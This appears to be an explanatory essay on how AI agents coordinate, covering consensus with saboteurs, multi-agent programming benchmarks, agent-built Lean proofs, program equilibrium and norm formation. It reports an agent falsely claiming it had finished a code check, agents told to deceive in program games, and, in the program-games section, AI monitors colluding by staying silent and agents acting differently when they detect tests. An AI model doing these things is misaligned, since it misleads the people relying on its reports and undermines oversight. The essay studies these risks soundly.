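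Three agents can't be sure of coordinating if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. Loyal lieutenants must both do the same thing, and they must obey a loyal commander. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. To be sure of obeying a loyal commander, he has to attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat if he really did hear "retreat". A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

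Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant compares the order he heard with the two orders the others report, and follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, a single lying lieutenant is outnumbered. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

A group of N agents can guarantee agreement despite B traitors only if N ≥ 3B + 1, so it takes four agents to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two. Lamport, Shostak and Pease also showed that this limit disappears if agents can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, which AI agents could do with ordinary cryptography. Either way, the mathematics guarantees only that a reliable procedure exists, and the agents still have to follow it.

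*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether AI agents could agree on a number when saboteurs tried to pull them towards 0 or 50. The 15 honest agents ran a model with only 3 billion parameters. In theory, they can tolerate seven saboteurs, because the total of 22 agents is more than three times seven. In one set of trials, the agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no saboteurs, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. With six saboteurs, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

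Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical computer science. Before an agent sees the proposed numbers, a short program removes the B lowest and the B highest. Every remaining number lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers. If a saboteur's number remains, the program must have removed B numbers at least as high. At most B − 1 of those came from the other saboteurs, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same holds at the low end. With this filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs with two saboteurs and all ten with four.

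Even without saboteurs, using the filter to remove the six highest and six lowest numbers raised the success rate from six runs in ten to all ten. But that left each agent with only two or three proposals to consider, so the filter largely determined the decision. Ordinary software can evidently make a group of weak agents reliable at this kind of task. The method needs an upper limit on the number of saboteurs, and a cleverer saboteur could get past the filter by proposing numbers from the middle of the range. It also needs proposals that a program can sort, which rules out most plans and designs.

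### Pairs of programmers

Most work doesn't come with a list of permitted answers. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 ways in which teams of agents go wrong and grouped them into three classes:

- Specification failures occur when roles or instructions are unclear or an agent doesn't follow them, for instance by repeating a step it has already finished.
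- Inter-agent misalignment occurs when agents don't give each other the information they need, or restart a conversation and lose their progress.
- Verification failures occur when nobody checks the result properly. Incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the failures and incorrect checks 9.1%.

In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) argues that misalignment between agents is the hardest class of failure to fix. A developer can often clarify a role by rewriting the instructions, but this does little to help an agent that can't work out what its partner needs to know.

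*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents work together on 652 programming tasks. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. The agents work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often.

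The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages, yet pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Talking did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits clashed in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on where to edit isn't enough. One pair divided up the lines correctly and still failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

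Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find the causes.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent explained its plan, but its partner worked as if the plan did not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | An agent left a question unanswered or did not share what its partner needed | 26% |

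In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training also makes agents often ignore a partner's true reports, because developers teach models to doubt claims they can't verify. This doubt protects the models from dishonest users. Agents could avoid both errors by pasting the finished code into their messages. Some successful pairs did something similar by agreeing on exact line numbers or confirming who would do which part.

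### When a team helps

A team may do worse than one agent even if its members communicate well, because messages take time and leave things out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, giving each team about the same total computing budget as a single agent.

Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, raising the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. But every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents in a game about crafting objects. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the first two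 jobs hardly needed doing, and spent much of its budget on messages. Across all six kinds of task, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. Large teams could still be useful for capable models, because this comparison used a fixed budget, so each added agent left less for the others. In practice, people often use a team to spend more computing power than one agent can use.

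Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them search 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21. However, the team used about four times as much text, and roughly half its finds were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods used a similar amount of text per flaw. The comparison gives little evidence that talking made the search more efficient, but it shows that 45 agents can share a job without getting in each other's way when one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work.

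### Two large mathematical projects

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an unreleased Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The agents wrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In 11 days, they wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

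Their first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research group DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

Each task on Prove2Me is a card with one statement to prove. If a statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent can split it into smaller ones. The platform records which statements a proof relies on, and if a proof of A relies on B and C, one agent can write it while others work on B and C. Because every statement has its own file, the agents don't have to edit the same code. They can also search descriptions of finished theorems to avoid proving them again.

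The platform removed the main difficulty that the programmers in CooperBench faced. An agent couldn't simply claim to have finished, because a card counted as proved only after the proof checker accepted the proof. But the checker couldn't identify false statements, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that got past one reviewer on the last day. A second agent caught it by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about.

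Humans wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents divided the work among themselves, but people chose the goal, built the platform, and occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one of the main intermediate results soon. The agents could also follow a published account of the proof and reuse code from earlier human projects.

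*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that tested whether agents still needed that structure. One lead agent and 999 helpers had general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me, including a shared database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The lead had instructions to divide up the problem and assign the parts. No researcher steered the team, although the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The agents finished in 28.7 hours and produced a third as much text as the first team.

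They had a large head start, though. The researchers gave them a sketch of the proof, 47 lemmas from the first run and a list of 60 statements, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. Much of the hardest planning was already done before they began. Even so, the second run used more than ten times as many agents as the first and was only about nine times as fast. Some steps have to wait for others, however many agents are available.

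People directed more of the work at Axiom Math, a company that uses AI to prove theorems. Its project was on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof, by roughly 100 mathematicians, is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

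The agents began with a plan from the company. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) shows 108 milestones in this plan, based on 139 papers and books. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the work comprised about 380 smaller tasks. The project credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics. When the agents found a false claim in a published argument from 1986, the company worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

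Both projects suited teams of agents unusually well. Mathematicians had already worked out the overall argument, the work split into thousands of pieces, and a computer could check each piece. Few jobs in a company or a government have all three features. The projects are strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a very large scale, but weak evidence that they could do so without a plan and a reliable way to check results.

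### Better models and larger groups

Newer models avoid some of the failures seen in CooperBench. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes, but most were left out of the shared program, often because they conflicted with one another. Newer models got most of their changes accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this mainly by keeping to their own files, which avoided conflicts but meant they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, but their games, like all the others, were bad.

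Better models are also better at sharing information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, while the decisive facts are divided among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chooses correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. People make the same mistake in meetings, where they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

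Ignored messages, forgotten promises and unshared facts therefore look largely like weaknesses of particular models. The losses of the Claude Opus 5 agents in the simulated laboratory show that these errors haven't disappeared, but developers can train models to make fewer of them.

Other problems grow with the number of agents. If every agent has to keep track of every other, a group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could get out of sync, which is 6 pairs for four agents, 120 for 16 and 499,500 for 1,000. A shared database or a lead agent reduces the number of connections to about one per agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) presents experiments in which efficiency did not rise in proportion to the number of agents, and proposes organising them around fixed roles to limit communication overhead. The title refers to software engineer Frederick Brooks's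 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

The effect of group size also depends on whether one mistake can ruin the result, as it can when agents have to agree on a number. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding a plan that everyone has to understand, four agents succeed 81% of the time and 16 agents only 44%. Larger groups do better when one success is enough, as in much of the work on Prove2Me. If each agent has a 10% chance of proving a lemma, 16 independent attempts find a proof about 81% of the time, and the failed attempts use only time and computing power.

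Khatua and colleagues found that AI agents succeeded less often on 46 programming tasks as the number of agents increased. Two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Some decline is natural if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each feature had the same independent chance of success as in the pairs, three agents would have succeeded 57% of the time and four 47%. The larger groups did worse than this, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

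These calculations assume independent errors, but copies of one model often make the same errors. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another test, agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Similarity helps copies settle on a convention, but it is a disadvantage when they need to make different choices. Using models from several developers might help, though it would make the agents somewhat less predictable.

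In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three of the smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write programs that play social dilemmas in groups of up to 256. The programs could neither talk to nor recognise each other. Some were written for selfish users and others for users who cared about the whole group. In one game, the players harvest a resource that grows back. When all the programs were written for users who cared about the group, Claude's and GPT's did well in groups of every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 their total was only halfway between the worst possible and the best.

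Results were much worse when users could copy whichever instructions had earned others the most. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games that Willis and colleagues tested, and players got 4% to 23% of the possible gain, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four. Opposed interests cause this loss, as they do defection in one-shot dilemmas and free-riding by reasoning models.

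One of the games is difficult even for players who all want the best total. Each player either keeps 1 or contributes it, and everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, which avoids a disaster. In a group of 64, the total is highest, at 160, when exactly 32 players contribute, and it falls to 128 when all of them do. The public-spirited programs tended to contribute too much, because none of them could tell who should hold back. If each player tossed a coin in the first round, the group would fall short of 32 contributors about 45% of the time, though players could adjust in later rounds after seeing how many had contributed. If they had a numbered list of members, the odd-numbered players could contribute and the group would get the best total from the start.

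## Can agents that read each other's code trust each other?

The programs in the experiment by Willis and colleagues could not recognise one another. When programs can read each other's code before they act, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other will do. This can give selfish agents a reason to cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. People can't do this because they can't hand over a complete description of how they will decide. Code-reading is therefore the main theoretical reason to expect AI agents to cooperate better than humans, although the theory assumes conditions that today's AI systems don't meet.

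### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Each submits a program to play for them, which receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in his 2004 paper *Program equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would gain by submitting a different one.

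The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1, so she has no reason to switch, and neither does Bob. In the ordinary game, Alice does better by defecting because her choice can't affect Bob's, but here her choice of program changes what Bob's program does.

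Conitzer and Oesterheld apply this idea to two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If donors insisted that the funds publish their code, each could give to the climate on condition that the other did too.

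CliqueBot would not help these funds, because each fund's AI would probably contain code about its own town. Even adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to end cooperation, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. Alice could give her program a list of other programs to accept, but it would still defect against any harmless program she hadn't thought of.

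### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. It could try to find out by running the other program. But if the other program does the same, each keeps running the other forever and neither acts.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other instead. One of them is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

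```
DupocBot(k), playing against program X:
    search every possible proof of up to k characters
    if one proves that X cooperates with DupocBot(k):
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The limit k ensures that the search ends. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can also cooperate with programs that look nothing like it, including those written in other languages, as long as there is a short enough proof that they will cooperate with it.

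Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" can also prove C itself. Let C be "both programs cooperate". If C has a short enough proof, each program will find that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate too. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove that if C has a proof, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C then has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

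Löb's theorem has a short proof, although the theorem itself may look circular. Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves, such as this sentence S: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. A computer can check that proof step by step, so there is also a proof that S has a proof.
2. Together, these two proofs give a proof that both programs cooperate.
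3. The programs cooperate if such a proof exists. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. This is exactly what S states, so steps 1 to 3 have proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, step 3 shows that both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to trust the other first. The argument also works for two different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues proved this for programs with unlimited time to search, and Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

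The same logic can produce mutual defection. CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", seems more likely to cooperate than DupocBot because it cooperates by default. But if there were a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other, both would find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so they do defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that, similarly, human institutions that cooperate only because they know little about each other may stop cooperating once they open their records.

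Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for a standard proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof that one bot could use into an equally long proof for the other, so their searches either both succeed or both fail. The bots respond to the search result in opposite ways, so one must cooperate and the other defect. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

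The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column when k is large.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. The work exposed an error by Critch and colleagues, who had stated that a program which defects "if my cooperation implies your defection" would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The program actually defects against everyone when k is large. Specialists misjudged a program that fits in a few lines, so the designers of more complicated agents could easily misjudge theirs.

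DupocBot earns only 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with copies of itself. Critch and colleagues point out that such programs could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would leave defectors with fewer programs to exploit. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length, but nobody knows whether two copies of it cooperate, because each has to prove that a search by the other would find nothing, and this proof may not fit within the limit.

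### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for a program to run its opponent's code without getting stuck in an endless loop. With a small probability, say 1%, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code to see how the opponent would act against it, then makes the same move.

When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Each program in this chain has a 1% chance of ending it by cooperating, so the chain ends after 100 programs on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. If Alice submits a program that always defects, Bob's program cooperates with it 1% of the time. Alice's expected payoff is then 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 if she submits Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld likens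 his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

This method doesn't require anyone to understand the opponent's code, so it could in principle work with a neural network. But running a large AI system a hundred times to make one decision could take a lot of computing power. The problem is worse in larger groups because with three players, each program has to run the other two, which may each run two more. Each simulation starts 1.98 more on average, so the process may never end.

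*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The programs use the list to decide how many levels of simulation to run, so they all stop at the same depth. The method still relies on programs being unable to detect whether they are in a simulation, because a program that could would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

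### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Tennenholtz proved that program games have a very wide range of equilibria, a result that game theorists call a folk theorem. Players can reach a set of expected payoffs in a program equilibrium if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The players could produce these payoffs in the original game by each choosing an action independently, possibly at random.
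- Each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst to it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet the two conditions. Alice could also submit a program that always cooperates with Bob's, while Bob's cooperates with hers only 60% of the time. Each program defects against any other program. Alice then expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and Bob expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Alice may think this unfair, but she would get at most 1 by switching alone.

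Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and agents with different goals would still have to settle on the same equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues expected this to be harder with more agents. Three agents dividing a prize by majority vote could read one another's code perfectly and still disagree about the shares.

### Partial transparency

Agents will often know something about one another without seeing all the code, such as which company built the other agent or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases with eight small programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. In their simulations, programs that scored higher became more common. When each program could identify exactly which program it faced, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, even though universal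 defection was also an equilibrium.

They then replaced this knowledge with a signal that gave each program only the probabilities of facing each of the eight. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would have cooperated with under full information. The probability it required was its level of caution. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

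More transparency generally supported more cooperation, but the increase was sudden. In one version, the signals reflected how similarly the programs behaved, and the programs required an 80% probability. At 47% transparency, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only a 50% probability could cooperate fully at 14% transparency, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

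These thresholds apply to eight programs the researchers selected, and a different set could have different thresholds. Two of the matches also depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The general pattern is plausible because an agent that knows more about its partner can more easily avoid rewarding a defector. But CupodBot shows that agents can also use what they learn as a reason to defect.

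Duclaux and colleagues consider this cooperation dangerous in some settings. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another's work, and the two could collude if each could predict that the other would stay silent. Transparency between the systems might then make them less safe for people, even though it helps them cooperate.

### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can already predict fairly well how short programs will behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid comments and the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced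 all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Today's models are much better at programming and would probably predict more accurately.

Imperfect predictions can support cooperation. Suppose Bob's program cooperates if it predicts that Alice's will, and its prediction is correct with probability a. If Alice's program cooperates, her expected payoff is 2a. If it defects, her expected payoff is 3(1 − a) + a, or 3 − 2a. Cooperating is better for her if a is above 75%. However, the people who wrote the 239 strategies weren't trying to fool a reader, while Alice would have a reason to write code that looks cooperative but isn't.

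Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each, writing a new program for each match that could read its opponent's code. Between matches, they saw the results and each other's programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but didn't substantially outperform their opponents overall.

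The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that copied the opponent's earlier moves. In a simulation where more successful types of agent became more common, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins and can take the other player's, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

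This is good evidence that language models can take part in program games, but weak evidence that reading each other's code makes them cooperate. The players met repeatedly, so they could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. A better test would have them play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, against a new opponent whose code they could read.

### From short programs to neural networks

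An AI agent based on a language model is far harder to analyse than DupocBot. The agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and no known method can prove how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet".

Agents could avoid this problem by letting a short program decide for them. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models write strategies as readable code and revise them in response to the other players' code. Two agents could trade this way if a program controlled the payment and the delivery. A short program for running a company or keeping a peace treaty would be much harder to write, because important decisions depend on events that nobody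 predicted. The agents would have to use their own judgement in those cases, so the other side would again have to trust a neural network.

Critch and colleagues argue that the results don't depend on rigid logic. In one variation, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%. Critch and colleagues also expect the results to extend to any agent that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how many resources this takes. This might include neural networks, but the programs in the theorems still find proofs about each other, and an agent that only strongly suspects its partner will cooperate could be wrong.

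Searching for proofs could also take too long, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But an agent that wants others to trust it can supply the proof, and checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one. Critch and colleagues note that two DupocBots would cooperate in a fraction of a second if the right proof were the first one they tried. DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, so its opponents benefit from being easy to understand. If many agents behaved like DupocBot, developers would have a commercial reason to build AI systems that others can check.

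### Is the code on display the code that is running?

A proof about a program is useless if the agent runs a different one. Suppose Alice shows Bob the code of DupocBot but secretly runs a program that always defects. Bob's DupocBot proves that the program it was shown will cooperate, so Bob's program cooperates and Alice gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, reading code adds no equilibrium outcomes to those of the original game (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect.

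Testing the other agent doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that can tell tests from real interactions can behave well in every test and differently in a real interaction.

A running AI system is particularly hard to verify because its owner usually controls the computer. The owner could replace the model after an inspection, or keep the model and change its instructions. Another program could alter the model's decisions before they take effect. An inspector would therefore have to check the whole system, and keep checking until the agreement ended.

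Agents have several ways to make cheating harder:

- They could have a neutral party run both programs. Smart contracts, which are programs that many computers run and check on a shared public ledger, already do this for some payments.
- They could use computer chips that sign a statement of which program they have loaded. Both sides would have to trust the maker of the chip.
- They could send copies to inspect each other in a sealed environment, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested.

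None of these methods shows what an agent is doing on other computers. Alice could let an honest copy of herself sign a treaty while another copy broke it elsewhere. A new system that both sides watch being built may be easier to check than one already running.

Imperfect verification can be enough if there is little to gain by cheating. Suppose Bob never mistakes an honest program for a fake and detects a fake with probability a. Alice gets 2 if she is honest and expects 3 − 2a if she cheats, so Bob needs to catch only half of all fakes to remove her incentive to cheat. But if successful cheating were worth 100 to Alice instead of 3, he would have to catch about 99%. Code-reading is therefore more likely to help with routine trade than with agreements where a single betrayal could be decisive.

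### Commitment races

Readable code can also help an agent make threats. Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 10 units. Each asks for a share, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than 10. Alice submits a program that asks for 8 whatever Bob does. If Bob reads it before he chooses his own program, the best he can do is ask for 2. If he couldn't read it, he might think she was bluffing.

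Bob would have preferred to commit first. In a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo worried that agents would hurry to bind themselves before thinking carefully about the consequences. If Alice and Bob both commit to asking for 8, both get nothing. Greater intelligence may not prevent this, because an agent that can predict another's commitment has a reason to give in to it. It may therefore prefer to commit before it makes the prediction.

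Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Barasz's co-authors, replied that such a race occurs only if agents give in too easily. Suppose Bob considers an equal split fair, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If Alice asks for 6, Bob can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, and if she asks for 8, with a probability slightly below 5/8. In both cases Alice expects slightly less than 5, so she gains nothing by asking for more than half. She can read this policy in Bob's code before she decides, and a selfish Alice would ask for 5.

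Under this policy, negotiations can fail when the two sides disagree about what is fair. If Alice sincerely believes that she deserves 6, they will fail about one time in six. Bob also has to adopt the policy before he learns what Alice has committed to, because once he knows, he would do better to accept whatever she leaves him. His policy is therefore also an early commitment, though a much safer one than a fixed demand for 8.

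Agents could remove part of the advantage of moving first by revealing their programs at the same time. Each would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the program but stops matching if the agent changes it. Once both fingerprints were public, the agents would exchange programs. Alice couldn't adjust her demand after reading Bob's code, so Bob could safely submit a program that demands 5 if hers does and doesn't give way if hers demands more. This can't help if Alice committed to demanding 8 before she agreed to take part.

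## Do groups of AI agents form norms on their own?

Agents that can't read one another's code need another way to predict what the others will do. Shared habits can be enough, and groups of language models form them quickly when every member benefits. There is much less evidence that they create and enforce rules that some members would gain by breaking.

### How a convention forms without a designer

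*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* discusses David Lewis's example of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after a few minutes. If both people rang back, each found the line engaged, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. A rule that the original caller rings back would have solved the problem, and so would a rule that the other person does. Residents settled on the first rule without anyone proposing it.

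Suppose that when a call drops, 60% of callers and 60% of recipients follow the rule that the caller rings back, and the rest follow the opposite rule. A caller who rings back reconnects 60% of the time, and one who waits reconnects 40% of the time. For recipients, waiting works 60% of the time and ringing back works 40% of the time. Everyone therefore does better by following the more common rule, and each person who switches to it makes it more common still, though its first small majority may have arisen by chance.

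*Convention for One Thought* argues that even one person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. An AI agent with a short memory could do the same by always saving its notes under the same file name.

### Why a norm also needs a shared classification

Nobody has to enforce the telephone rule, because a person who breaks it loses the connection. Punishment becomes necessary when an agent gains by harming others, who then have to agree on which acts to punish. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, study this problem in a market with no police and no court that can impose a penalty. One seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who agree to a price before delivery. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering less than it promised. The buyers can respond only by refusing to buy for one period.

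Suppose a seller charges each of two buyers 100, an honest delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller values next period's profit at 90% of this period's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. If only that buyer boycotts, the seller loses one future sale, worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 81, so it stays honest.

A boycott also hurts the buyers, who give up a purchase that would probably have benefited them. A buyer who expects to boycott alone has no reason to do it. The buyers are in much the same position as the stag hunters, but they may also disagree about whether the seller did anything wrong. One buyer may keep no stock, so a delivery two days late stops its factory, while the other considers a two-day delay normal. If each relies on its own judgement, the second buyer won't join the boycott and the seller can keep delivering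 late.

Hadfield and Weingast's remedy is a "common logic", a public method of sorting acts into wrongful and not wrongful. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court could provide one without any power to punish, because the buyers do that themselves. The common logic only ensures that they punish the same acts.

In the model, a buyer gives up a purchase from a seller who cheated someone else in order to preserve a protection that it may need later. If the buyer doesn't join the boycott, it reveals that joint punishment has broken down, and the seller can then cheat both buyers safely. A buyer loses this reason to join if the elders uphold only the other buyer's complaints or change their rules every week, so Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the classification has to be general, stable and open to everyone's grievances.

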